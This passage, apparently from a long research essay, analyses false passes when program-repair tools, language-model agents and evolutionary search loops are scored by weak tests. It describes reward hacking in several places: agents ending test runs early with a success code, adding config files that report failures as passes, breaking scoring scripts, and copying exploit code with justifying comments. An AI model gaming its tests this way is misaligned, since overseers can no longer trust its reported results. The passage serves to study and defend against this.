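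This result undermines the claim that free sharing sets a lower limit on the computing needed for a discovery. The law still holds, because 28 per cent more paths at 128 units is a small gain compared with the slowdown the law describes. Zhou and colleagues' explanation also makes the result look less like an effect of sheer numbers. AFL doubles the number of mutations it gives to an input that has just led to a new path. When two cores reach the same path at the same time, both of their inputs get the doubling, whereas on one core only the earlier input does. The parallel version therefore spends more mutations on promising inputs, which makes it a slightly better fuzzer.

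AlphaEvolve, an agent search loop, keeps a database of programs that works like the common collection. Such a database speeds up the discovery of a loophole when the steps toward it raise the score. They did in the Erdős polygon problem, so the search could approach the false solution gradually, building on each improvement. In the sorting task, half of the trick with the always-equal object earns no points, so a shared database doesn't help until one trial happens to contain the whole trick. The database then holds a candidate with a perfect score, which the loop can put into the prompt of every later trial.

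## What program repair showed about weak test suites

Fuzzing data cannot supply the per-trial probabilities for a test suite that scores solutions, but research on automated program repair comes closer. Since 2009, researchers have built tools that repeatedly edit a faulty program until it passes its tests. These tools are the closest precedent for an agent search loop because they search against an evaluator and return the candidate that satisfies it. Other researchers later checked the repaired programs by hand or with additional tests and counted those that had passed the original tests but were still wrong.

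### Generate-and-validate repair

A generate-and-validate repair tool takes a faulty program and a test suite. At least one test fails because of the bug, and the others pass and check behaviour that already works. The tool edits the program, runs the tests and repeats until a version passes them all or time runs out. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes all the available tests and correct if it also fixes the bug, so a patch that is plausible but incorrect is a false pass.

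GenProg, the best-known early tool, uses an evolutionary search. It finds statements that run during the failing tests, then deletes them or copies in statements from elsewhere in the same program. It scores each edited version by a weighted count of the tests it passes, and recombines and mutates the better versions. This is much like AlphaEvolve's cycle, with random edits in place of a language model's edits.

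In practice, the score gave GenProg little guidance. For most of the bugs its developers tried, only one test failed, so the unrepaired program already passed all the others and no version could score higher without passing every test. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) points out that evolution easily turns into random search in that situation. A second tool, RSRepair, does search at random, and its developers reported that it found patches faster and in fewer trials than GenProg. A third, AE, works through the possible edits deterministically.

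### The reported fixes re-examined

All three tools were tested on defects from a benchmark of 105 in eight C programs, including the PHP interpreter and libtiff, a library for image files. GenProg reportedly fixed 55 defects, AE 54, and RSRepair all 24 that it was tried on. Qi and colleagues obtained the patches, reran the tests and examined the patches that actually passed.

| Tool | Defects attempted | Reported fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
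|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |

More than half of the reported fixes were not even plausible, and were accepted because the test scripts were faulty. Of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, 73 checked only that the program exited with code 0, which usually means it finished normally, and ignored the image it produced. GenProg accepted 155 libtiff patches, and 137 of them gave wrong output on inputs from the test suite itself.

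The PHP tests had a more unusual fault. The script that decided whether each test passed was written in PHP, and GenProg's system ran it on the patched interpreter, so a patch could break the script. The system checked only part of the exit code, so it recorded a pass if the damaged interpreter crashed, or if it quit with code 0 although a test had failed. As a result, the system accepted 196 patches for PHP, but only 29 of them passed all the tests.

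These patches interfered with the scoring, as the always-equal candidate did in the sorting task. GenProg cannot read a test script or plan an attack on it, so interference doesn't require skill or intent. It can happen by chance whenever the evaluator depends on code that the candidate can change.

The remaining drop, from plausible patches to correct ones, came from missing tests. Qi and colleagues wrote a new test that exposes the fault in each plausible but incorrect patch they analysed, so anyone can confirm the verdict by running the test.

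### Patches that delete functionality

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as simply deleting one statement or block, or making the program return or exit early. The same was true of 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27. Typically, the only test that exercised a feature was the failing one, so removing the feature eliminated the failure without breaking any other test.

Some patches did serious damage. One libtiff bug was a faulty check for integer overflow, and the patches removed the check. This brought back a security hole from an earlier version that could let a remote attacker run code. Patches for the compression program gzip stopped it from decompressing ordinary files.

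Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that only removes functionality, to find out how much the elaborate search had contributed. Kali makes a condition always true or always false, inserts an early return, or deletes a statement. It tries these edits in a fixed order on the 500 statements most likely to be related to the bug. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for 3, at least as many of each as any of the other tools.

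Kali's results also give a rough minimum for how common false passes were. Kali never had more than 1,700 candidate patches for a defect. For 24 of the 105 defects, it found an incorrect patch that passed every test but no correct one. At least one in 1,700 candidates for each of those defects was therefore a false pass, and Kali typically found it within tens of minutes. Qi and colleagues had already repaired the scoring scripts, so these false passes were due only to missing tests.

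Qi and colleagues also reran GenProg wherever it had produced an incorrect patch, using the corrected scripts and a new test to rule out each of those patches. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the defects, all incorrect. After they added two more tests, it found none. Two rounds of fixes to the evaluator therefore stopped GenProg from finding patches that passed, at least with the same random seeds, but led to no correct repairs. GenProg could rarely have produced one. The possible edits of SPR, a later tool, included correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only three of those patches were within GenProg's range.

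### Held-out tests on student programs

Qi and colleagues had to judge patches to large programs one at a time. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured the same problem automatically on small programs with two independent test suites each. They collected 998 faulty programs that students in an introductory C course had submitted for six short assignments. The course instructor had written one suite from the requirements, and the researchers generated the other with a tool called KLEE to cover every branch of a reference solution. They used one suite to guide the repair and held out the other.

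When given the instructor's tests, GenProg found a plausible patch for 60 per cent of the programs that failed at least one of them. Its median patch passed only 75 per cent of the held-out tests, as did RSRepair's. When a program already passed most of its visible tests, RSRepair's patches were more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them, and GenProg's patches helped little.

One assignment asked for a function that returns the median of three numbers. A student's version failed when the third number was the median and the first was the largest. The KLEE suite for this assignment had six tests. The second number was smaller than the first in only one of them, which used the inputs 2, 0 and 1. The right answer is 1, the third number. GenProg produced a patch that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. The patched version passes all six tests, but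 it returns 8 for the inputs 6, 2 and 8, where the student's original correctly returned 6. The original passed six of the instructor's seven tests, and the patched version passed five.

Larger visible suites led to better patches. Both tools also produced better patches with the instructor's tests than with KLEE's, even though KLEE's covered every branch of the reference solution. Smith and colleagues tried to average out the errors by running several patches for the same bug and taking the most common output. This hardly helped, because repeated runs of one repair tool were correlated, like the trials of a single agent, and the patches were too similar.

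The students had also been working towards a test score. After each submission, they saw how many of the instructor's tests had passed, but not the tests themselves. Their final programs also failed held-out tests, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between the students' repairs and the tools'. So people, like tools that mutate code blindly, overfit when they work towards a score and only partly understand the task.

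### The ratio of plausible to correct patches

A tool that stops at its first plausible patch reveals little about how many others it could have found. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) therefore let two newer tools, SPR and Prophet, keep searching for 12 hours per defect. They used the same benchmark but left out 36 of its 105 defects because those were deliberate changes of functionality rather than bugs. Both tools make the same kinds of edits, such as tightening a condition or replacing one variable with another. SPR orders its candidate patches by hand-written rules, while Prophet uses a statistical model of patches written by human developers.

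Correct patches were much rarer than plausible ones. For 45 of the 69 defects, no version of the search contained a correct patch, and no version contained more than four for any defect. On the programs other than PHP, Prophet's standard configuration found 2,564 plausible patches, of which 7 were correct, or about one in 370. On PHP it found 285, of which 18 were correct, or about one in 16.

Long and Rinard attribute the difference to the tests. PHP has 8,471, and none of the other programs has more than 773. For three PHP defects, the tests rejected every explored patch except the correct ones. The explanation is reasonable, although PHP is a single program and its bugs may also have suited these tools better. Even in PHP, several defects had ten to a hundred times as many wrong patches as correct ones.

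Long and Rinard then enlarged the search space by letting the tools edit up to 2,000 statements instead of 200 and allowing more kinds of edit. This made the average number of candidate templates about 12 times as large. The table gives Prophet's results over all the programs.

| Prophet's results, in number of defects | Standard space | Largest space |
|---|---|---|
| A correct patch exists in the space | 19 | 24 |
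| The first plausible patch is correct | 15 | 6 |
| An incorrect plausible patch comes first | 4 | 11 |
| No plausible patch within 12 hours | 0 | 7 |

The larger space contained correct patches for five more defects, but Prophet delivered nine fewer. False passes account for most of the loss, since one came before the correct patch on seven more defects than in the smaller space. Lack of time also contributed, because Prophet was still working through hopeless candidates on seven defects when the 12 hours ended. The experiment therefore measures the effect of giving a searcher a larger space within a fixed time, not the effect of giving it more trials.

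With the standard search space, Prophet's first plausible patch was correct for 15 of the 69 defects, while GenProg had produced a correct patch for only one. Part of this gain came from a better range of edits, and part from the order in which Prophet tried them. If a developer reviews up to ten plausible patches per defect on the programs other than PHP, 45 reviews in Prophet's order yield correct patches for five defects, while about 76 reviews in random order yield correct patches for about two. Prophet's model favours edits that resemble those of human developers, and such edits are more often correct, even though the model has no information about the missing tests.

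### Repair by reasoning about the program

Some repair tools derive a patch by logic rather than by trying random edits. Angelix, for example, replaces a suspicious expression with an unknown and analyses the program to find which values would make the tests pass. It then constructs an expression that produces those values and differs as little as possible from the original. SemFix, its predecessor, works similarly.

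The reasoning is sound, but its premises come from the tests. If the tests require an expression that equals 1 when *x* is 1 and *y* is 2, both *x* and *y* − *x* pass, though they differ on almost every other input. Choosing between them requires more tests or a guess about what the programmer intended.

Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, tested four semantics-based repair tools on programs that each had two test suites. On the student programs that Smith and colleagues had collected, 61 of Angelix's 81 plausible patches failed at least one held-out test. On programs from a programming contest, 44 of its 81 failed. For SemFix and two variants of Angelix that construct expressions differently, the share of plausible patches that failed ranged from 68 to 90 per cent.

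Le and colleagues also gave the tools only part of each visible suite. They found that the share of overfitted patches hardly changed between a quarter and three quarters of the tests, and suggest that this kind of tool is less affected by small suites. The full suites did make a considerable difference for Angelix on the contest programs, however, where the share fell from 88 per cent with a quarter of the tests to 79 per cent with three quarters and 54 per cent with all of them.

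### What a programmer achieved with weak tests

*Can defects be fixed with weak test suites?* (Jiang and Xiong, 2017) argues that correct repair is possible even when the tests are weak. The study used ten random defects from each of five open-source Java projects in Defects4J, a standard benchmark whose tests are known to be weak. Jiang, a doctoral student with four years' experience of Java, tried to fix each defect within five hours. He had no documentation and no prior knowledge of the projects, so he worked from only the code and the tests, as a repair tool would. Once a patch passed every test, he compared it with the original developer's.

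He produced 47 plausible patches, 42 of them equivalent to the developer's, so he correctly fixed 84 per cent of the 50 defects. On 40 of the same defects, a Java version of GenProg produced two correct patches and six incorrect ones. The tests were equally weak for both, so the difference lies in how they produced their patches. A programmer infers what the function is meant to do from names, surrounding code and the tests, and then uses the tests to catch mistakes. GenProg's only source of information is the test results.

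The study depends on one person's work, and its strict standard of equivalence may have rejected some valid repairs. It also shows the limits of judgement. All five incorrect patches were incomplete. One failing test required the program to replace a quotation mark with its HTML code, and the patch did that. The developer's version also replaced the ampersand and several other characters, though nothing in the code or tests had indicated that they needed replacing. Jiang found no plausible patch for another three defects, which required specialist knowledge, for instance of floating-point precision.

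Together with the results for beginners, this means that the per-trial probability of a false pass depends on the proposer as well as the evaluator. Some of this judgement can also be built into a tool. ACS, which draws on existing source code and comments, fixed four of the 40 defects correctly and produced no incorrect patches, because it attempted very few defects.

### Attempts to strengthen the tests

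An obvious remedy is to generate more tests automatically. Test generators can produce any number of inputs, but each test also needs an expected output. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2017) took the expected outputs from the faulty program itself, as such generators normally do. The resulting tests therefore require the program to keep its existing behaviour, including the bug.

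They illustrate this with a calculator that adds correctly except when the first number is 10, when it subtracts. The generator derives a valid test from the inputs 5 and 5, with an expected result of 10. But its test for 10 and 8 expects 2, so every correct repair will fail it. A repair tool therefore cannot require a patch to pass all the generated tests. For tools like GenProg, Yu, Martinez and colleagues instead collected several plausible patches and chose the one that failed the fewest generated tests, assuming that a good repair changes little of the program's other behavior.

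On 224 Java bugs from Defects4J, the generated tests often changed which patch the tool delivered, but they rarely turned an incorrect result into a correct one. The method can catch a patch that breaks something that used to work, but it offers little protection against one that fixes only part of the bug, because the generated tests encode the rest of the bug as correct behaviour.

In *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair*, Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues (2017) avoided the need for expected outputs by using a fuzzer's oracle. Their system, Opad, runs the greybox fuzzer AFL on existing test inputs to create between 452 and 31,904 new ones per bug. It then runs the patched program on these inputs and checks for crashes, memory leaks and other memory errors. Since the program may contain unrelated bugs, Opad rejects a patch only if it does worse than the original on some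 input.

Opad rejected 321 of the 427 incorrect patches that several repair tools had produced for 45 bugs. This is a strong result for an oracle that uses no information about the program's purpose. It suits C programs especially, because deleting a check or an initialisation in C often leads to a memory error. It would miss a patch whose only fault is computing the wrong number.

But rejecting three quarters of the incorrect patches brought hardly any more correct repairs. With Opad filtering its candidates, SPR fixed 12 bugs correctly instead of 11. SPR delivers the first patch that survives, so it fixes a bug correctly only if its search space contains a correct patch and the filter catches every wrong patch that comes before it. If ten wrong patches come first and the filter has an independent 75 per cent chance of catching each, it catches all ten only about 6 per cent of the time.

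Yang and colleagues also examined the generated inputs that had not exposed any fault. For some bugs, up to 40 per cent of these inputs were relevant to the bug and might have exposed more bad patches with an oracle to judge the output. Fuzzing can therefore easily generate the inputs a test suite lacks, but it can't determine the correct outputs for them.

### Language-model patches on SWE-bench

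Language models have largely replaced these tools and write different-looking patches, but the tests used to judge them often come from the same kind of source. Each SWE-bench task is a real issue report from a Python project, and the scoring tests come from the change the project's developers made to resolve it. The developers wrote those tests to check their own solution, not to catch every wrong solution someone else might submit. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked, partly to remove tests that reject valid solutions.

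In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write additional tests and reviewed by hand each case where a submitted patch behaved differently from the developers' patch. They found 345 incorrect patches that SWE-bench had counted as passes, 169 in SWE-bench Verified and the rest in a smaller set, SWE-bench Lite.

Some of the errors came from missing tests and some from faulty scoring, as in the GenProg benchmark that Qi and colleagues had examined ten years earlier. The new tests exposed 170 incorrect patches in Lite and 92 in Verified. The program that reads results from the test logs also had defects. For example, it could mistake a comment for a test's name when the test's entry ran over two lines. Correcting the program exposed 64 incorrect patches in Lite and 79 in Verified, some of which the new tests had also caught.

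In one task, a function in the charting library seaborn had to fit curves to pairs of values even when some were missing. The only test removed a value from both lists. An agent's patch dropped the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the remaining lists had different lengths. This passed the test but failed on data with a gap in only one list. The agent's patch was a sensible-looking repair that covered only part of the problem, whereas GenProg would probably have deleted code.

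Agents also make mistakes by changing more than the issue requires. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), another audit, attributes 36.4 per cent of the patches it classed as certainly incorrect to faulty extra changes. It recommends running all of a project's functional tests on each patch, which would catch some of these errors with little extra effort.

The largest of the three audits, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), took 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. For each repair, a language model first wrote tests for related code that the existing tests did not reach. It then wrote subtly wrong versions of the developers' patch and, for each version that still passed, a test to reject it. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of the patches, or about 20 per cent. The leading system's score fell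 from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, which moved it to fifth place. UTBoost's tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches, so a low count of known false passes may only mean that the search for them was limited.

The 20 per cent figure could be too high or too low. The new tests can be too strict, because the model saw the developers' patch when it wrote them. A manual check found overly strict tests in 53 of the 500 tasks, and Yu, Cao and colleagues corrected them. If those 53 tasks are left out, 1,683 patches still fail, about 15 per cent of the total. Some verdicts also depend on how one reads the task. In one task, 25 patches fail because they don't convert a database password to text, which matters only if a user supplies a password that is not already text. The figure could also be too low, because the new tests may miss errors in the patches that pass.

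Yu, Cao and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. Only 14 were simple slips, such as a wrong type or an off-by-one error. Strong agents thus mostly fail by misunderstanding the task or by fixing only part of the bug, as Jiang did in his five incomplete patches.

The following table compares the share of incorrect patches among those that passed the available tests.

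| Proposer | Programs | Plausible patches | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | C benchmark | 110 | 95% |
| AE | C benchmark | 27 | 89% |
| Angelix | Student programs | 81 | 75% |
| Angelix | Contest programs | 81 | 54% |
| 30 leading agents of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 11,041 | 20% |
| One experienced programmer | Java projects | 47 | 11% |

The studies used different programs and different standards of correctness, which could explain small differences between their results but not the full range. Proposers that understand more of the task produce a much smaller share of false passes, even when the tests are weak. However, harder tasks do not come with better tests. When Yu, Cao and colleagues repeated their audit on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark, scores fell by 16.5 percentage points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

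GenProg ran the scoring tests on every candidate and kept searching until one passed, but an agent on SWE-bench works from the issue report and the code, and the benchmark runs the scoring tests only on its final patch. The false passes in the audit therefore arose without any search against the evaluator, so they directly measure the per-trial probability.

Thirty systems each submitted patches for 500 tasks, and 2,184 of the 15,000 submissions, about one in seven, were false passes. On the 251 tasks where the new tests rejected at least one patch, the rate was 29 per cent, compared with a probability of 1 per cent for the most common loophole in the five-loophole example. At a rate of 29 per cent, nine independent trials on one task have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one false pass. Whether a search loop would then submit it depends on what other candidates the loop has found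 and how it chooses among them.

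## What selection by score does to flawed candidates

A false pass reaches the user only if the loop selects it. Some loops stop at the first candidate that passes. Others run all their trials and return the highest scorer, and evolutionary loops also use high scorers as parents for later candidates. A larger budget affects the result differently in each case.

### Stopping at the first pass

Suppose each trial yields a correct candidate that passes with probability *c*, a false pass with probability *f*, and otherwise a candidate that the evaluator rejects. The loop discards rejected candidates, so only the first trial with a pass counts. On that trial, the candidate is false with probability

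*f* / (*f* + *c*)

The number of trials does not appear in this formula. On a given task, more trials make the loop more likely to submit something, but they do not change how trustworthy the submission is.

On an easy task with *c* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.03, 9 per cent of submissions are false. On a hard task with *c* = 0.001 and *f* = 0.01, 91 per cent are false. The share is higher on the hard task because each trial is a third as likely to produce a false pass but only 1/300 as likely to produce correct work.

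Larger budgets nevertheless raise the overall share of false submissions when a loop works on many tasks, because more of the hard tasks end in a submission. The table shows the expected results for 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones with these probabilities.

| Trials allowed per task | Correct submissions | False submissions | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 4 | 12% |
| 10 | 90 | 18 | 17% |
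| 100 | 97 | 70 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Raising the limit from 10 trials to 100 adds seven correct submissions and about 50 false ones. If a false submission does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is nine trials, even if trials cost nothing.

### Measurements of repeated sampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) published the first systematic study of this limit for language models, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, originally titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They had models write many solutions to short Python problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the benchmarks' original tests as the evaluator, and much larger test suites to check which passing solutions were correct. Resampling cannot lower the share of passing solutions that are wrong on a given task, so accuracy has a ceiling however many solutions a model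 writes. For many of the weaker models, that ceiling was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

The share of passes that were false rose with the number of attempts, which at first surprised the researchers because each attempt is independent of the last. They attribute the rise to the same effect as in the table. Most tasks were either very easy or very hard for a given model, and the easy ones finished early, leaving mostly hard ones for later attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they estimate that an attempt succeeds 87 per cent of the time on easy tasks and 13 per cent on hard ones, and that the tests accept a quarter of wrong solutions. The false share of passes, *f*/(*f* + *c*), is then about 4 per cent on easy tasks and 63 per cent on hard ones.

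Stroebl and colleagues also weighed the harm of false passes against the benefit of correct solutions. When a false pass did four times as much harm as a correct solution did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. When the harm was great enough, it was best not to attempt the tasks at all. The share of false passes climbed steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command families, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

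Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same trend in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted an answer, then asked human experts to examine a sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28 per cent of the answers false for problems that took two attempts, 35 per cent for three or four, and 49 per cent for five to eight. A long run of failures is evidence that the task is hard, so an answer that finally passes deserves more suspicion than one that passes at once. Two language models that judged the same answers rated only 24 and 13 per cent of the hardest group false.

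Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the formula also holds for a loop that runs all *n* trials and picks at random among the candidates that passed. The chance of submitting correct work is then

*c* / (*f* + *c*) × [1 − (1 − *f* − *c*)ⁿ]

The first factor limits the success rate, and the second is the chance that any candidate passes. Once one candidate passes, further trials are therefore wasted unless the loop has another way to tell passing candidates apart. In simulations on programming-contest problems, stopping at the first passing candidate achieved about the same success rate with 5 to 25 per cent less computing.

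A stronger model changes both *c* and *f*. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that 1.5 per cent of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the tests, compared with 31 per cent of GPT-4o's. The paper presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, but Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing solutions that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Both results can be true because a strong model makes few mistakes, but the ones it makes are subtle. Suppose a weak model is right 5 per cent of the time and a strong one 90 per cent, and their wrong solutions pass at Iyengar's two rates. Then 22 per cent of the weak model's passing solutions are wrong, compared with 3 per cent of the strong model's.

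### Keeping the highest score

When the evaluator gives a numerical score, the loop usually runs all its trials and returns the highest scorer. Suppose an exploit, meaning a candidate that uses a loophole, outscores all honest work, and each trial produces one with probability ε. The exploit wins unless every trial misses it, so after *n* trials it wins with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001, selection picks the exploit about 1 per cent of the time after 10 trials, 10 per cent after 100 and 63 per cent after 1,000. These figures come from the formula for the chance of finding a single loophole, which applies here because one find is enough to invalidate the result.

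The outcome is less severe if honest work can also reach the top score, as when the score is the number of tests passed. The loop then chooses among tied candidates, and with enough trials the chance of a false result approaches *f*/(*f* + *c*), where *f* and *c* now count only candidates that pass every test. A score without a reachable maximum, such as speed, does not limit the risk in this way.

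Iyengar derives the general rule that, as the number of trials grows, the chance that the returned candidate is correct approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the highest scores. An evaluator may rank almost all candidates properly and still fail under heavy search, because only its accuracy at the top of the range matters. Iyengar tested the rule on answers ranked by a combined score from several judges and reward models. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, the highest scorer was correct 86 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for answers that a judge had accepted. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the highest scorer was correct only about 43 per cent of the time, which was worse than asking a single judge to accept or reject answers.

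Selection can also fail when the evaluator and the agent misinterpret the task in the same way. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models generate 64 programs per task and selected among them using tests written by a language model. On 4 to 21 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, the selector returned a wrong program although a correct one was available. When they added a misleading sentence to the task descriptions without changing the hidden tests, this failure rate rose by 0.4 to 8.4 percentage points in all eleven combinations of model and benchmark. The model writing the tests was given the same sentence and wrote fewer tests that contradicted it. Removing the sentence from only that model's prompt reduced the failures, so extra candidates and tests help less when they come from the same mistaken reading of the task.

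### Selection compared with training and prompting

A score can also guide training, which adjusts the model's weights, or repeated edits to a prompt that the model uses on every task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses mathematics to compare both methods with selection, without new experiments on models.

Wahi uses a bound from earlier work on how far selection can move the system from its ordinary behaviour. Returning the best of *n* candidates shifts the distribution of outputs by at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. This bound grows slowly, from 1.4 at 10 candidates to 5.9 at 1,000. A second bound applies to all three methods. If the evaluator's errors lie within a range of width *M*, a shift of size *d* can increase its average overrating by at most *M*√(*d*/2).

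Together, the two bounds guarantee little. Suppose scores run from zero to one and the evaluator never underrates a candidate, so that *M* is 1. With 20 or more candidates, the combined bound allows the largest possible error. Yet with 20 candidates, an exploit with a one in 1,000 chance per trial would be selected only about 2 per cent of the time. The bound is much more pessimistic because it must hold for every evaluator, including those with very common loopholes.

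Wahi also proves that if one method can produce every behaviour that another can, the first method's worst possible error is at least as large as the second's. Training may therefore be more dangerous than selection, because it can make an output common even if the original model would almost never have produced it, while selection can return only what the model has sampled. But a larger shift in output probabilities is not necessarily worse. In a counterexample, three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, but the evaluator gives the second one a point. A large shift toward the first output lowers the average overrating from 0.33 to 0.15, while a small shift toward the second raises it to 0.40.

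An exploit in a prompt differs from a selected exploit mainly in that it affects every later task instead of spoiling one result. Wahi describes a production system in which an edited prompt used the vocabulary favoured by a model acting as judge. The share of explanations that the judge approved rose from 23 to 80 per cent, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

### Breeding from high scorers

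Evolutionary loops can spread an exploit to later candidates in a similar way. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that divides its programs among five separate populations, or islands, of at most five programs each. Vesper chooses a parent from the top fifth by score 70 per cent of the time, and on an island of five that is always the highest-scoring program. If that program contains an exploit, it becomes the parent of at least 70 per cent of the island's next candidates. If nine in ten of its offspring keep the exploit, about 63 per cent of those candidates contain it, even if only one trial in 1,000 would have found the exploit from a parent that lacked it. Vesper also copies the best programs to neighbouring islands at regular intervals, which can spread the exploit further.

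If the loop returns the highest scorer, the first exploit already spoils the result, whether or not the loop breeds from it. Breeding from the exploit does leave fewer legitimate candidates, which matters if someone later rejects the exploit and looks for the next best program. It can also make a loophole easier to reach if each step toward it raises the score, as in the Erdős polygon problem.

A greybox fuzzer benefits from kept inputs in much the same way, and sharing them among parallel fuzzers greatly increased coverage in Böhme and Falk's experiment. But a fuzzer keeps inputs for reaching new code, so another input that takes the same path adds nothing. The fuzzer therefore spends its effort on unexplored code, and its kept inputs tend to lead to many different bugs. Breeding by score tends to produce many copies of one exploit, because an exploit scores just as highly the hundredth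 time as the first.

AlphaEvolve's database is in between. It uses islands and a method called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program in each of many categories instead of only the best overall. This rewards some novelty, but the score still determines which program is kept in each category.

### Hack checks in evolutionary search

To keep candidates from inheriting exploits, Vesper has a second agent read a candidate's code after the evaluator has scored it and decide whether the code solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper never uses a flagged candidate as a parent.

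Ishibashi and colleagues tested the system on packing 26 circles into a unit square to maximise the sum of their radii, running each configuration twice. With GPT-5.2-Codex as the agent, the check flagged 7.8 per cent of candidates, or 16.6 per cent when agents could look up earlier trials. It flagged none with a smaller model from the same family. These flags are the reviewing model's judgements, and two models with two runs per configuration are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that more capable models hack more. At 7.8 per cent per trial, though, 37 independent trials would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one flagged candidate.

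Without the check, the highest score in the GPT-5.2-Codex runs exceeded 10¹⁰, while the best valid packing scored about 2.636, so a loop that returned its highest scorer would have returned an invalid result. A simpler check would also have caught that candidate, because the circles' total area cannot exceed the square's, which limits the sum of the radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. An exploit that scored 2.64 would have passed this simpler check, and someone would have had to examine the packing itself to catch it.

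Ishibashi and colleagues' results don't support their claim that the check improved the search for the stronger model. After the researchers discarded impossible scores, the best result without access to earlier trials was 2.63599 both with and without the check. When the model had access to earlier trials, the best result was slightly lower with the check. The unchecked loop found equally good valid packings even though exploits could become parents. This may be because the loop sometimes chooses low scorers as parents, or because this problem needs few valid trials.

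Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, treats reward hacking as a normal risk and describes three forms. When the score adds up several goals, the search may improve one and neglect the rest. When breaking a constraint only lowers the score, a candidate may still score higher overall by breaking it. Candidates may also exploit the evaluator itself, for instance through rounding errors or leaked test data. For the first problem, Google recommends adjusting the weights, which may take two or three trial runs. For the second, it recommends raising the penalties.

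To guard against exploitation of the evaluator, Google recommends fixing random seeds and checking the winners on held-out data afterwards. Fixed seeds prevent a candidate from winning through a lucky draw, but they also let the search fit the cases those seeds produce, so the held-out check is needed too. That check can stop a false winner from reaching the user, but it runs after the loop has used trials on the exploit's descendants. Vesper therefore runs its check before parent selection.

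Google Cloud also suggests rejecting programs that use certain system functions, checking that the code outside the editable part is unchanged, running each program twice on the same input, and treating a run of a few microseconds as a sign of stored answers. It advises users to keep the scoring code in a file the model cannot see. Hiding the code should make deliberate exploits rarer, but GenProg broke PHP's test script without being able to read it.

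### Exploits passed between agents

Agents can also pick up exploits from one another's work without any program choosing parents. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on programming problems using an evaluator with known loopholes. The models learned to end the test process early with a success code, or to add a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed. Before solving a new task, other agents without this training saw some of these models' passing submissions to other tasks, presented as a teammate's earlier work. A stricter evaluator confirmed which of these agents' own passes were exploits.

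When models were given ten examples of work from the model that favoured the configuration file, confirmed exploits made up 85 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions, 77 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 17 per cent of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.5's rate was below 1 per cent on its first attempts. When its first attempt failed and it could revise its code after seeing the test output, it produced an exploit in about a quarter of cases.

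Hu and colleagues also arranged agents in chains, in which each agent saw *k* passing submissions from the one before. Suppose a small share *x* of those submissions are exploits. The next agent then sees an exploit with probability of about *kx*. Let θ be the probability that it produces an exploit after seeing one, and *u* the probability that it otherwise produces passing work. Exploits will make up about *Rx* of its own passing submissions, where

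*R* = *k*θ / *u*

Exploits spread if *R* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. With five examples and θ = 0.1, *R* is 2 on a hard task where *u* is 0.25, but only 0.63 on an easy one where *u* is 0.8. As in *f*/(*f* + *c*), exploits do better on hard tasks because there is less honest work to compete with them.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, the estimated *R* was 3.4 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the copied code carried comments justifying the exploit, and below 1 when it did not. These comments became more frequent and persuasive along the chain, so the exploit became more likely to be copied, even though comments did not raise the score.

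If a reviewer checks submissions before agents share them, *R* is multiplied by the reviewer's acceptance rate for exploits divided by its acceptance rate for other passing work. With *R* at 3.4, exploits start to decline once this ratio is below about 0.29. Most reviewing models accepted more exploits when told that a submission had passed the original evaluator.

The experiment shows that exploits can spread. It doesn't measure how often they arise in ordinary use, because the researchers had deliberately produced the first exploiting agents and the evaluator's loopholes were well known.

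### When honest improvements win

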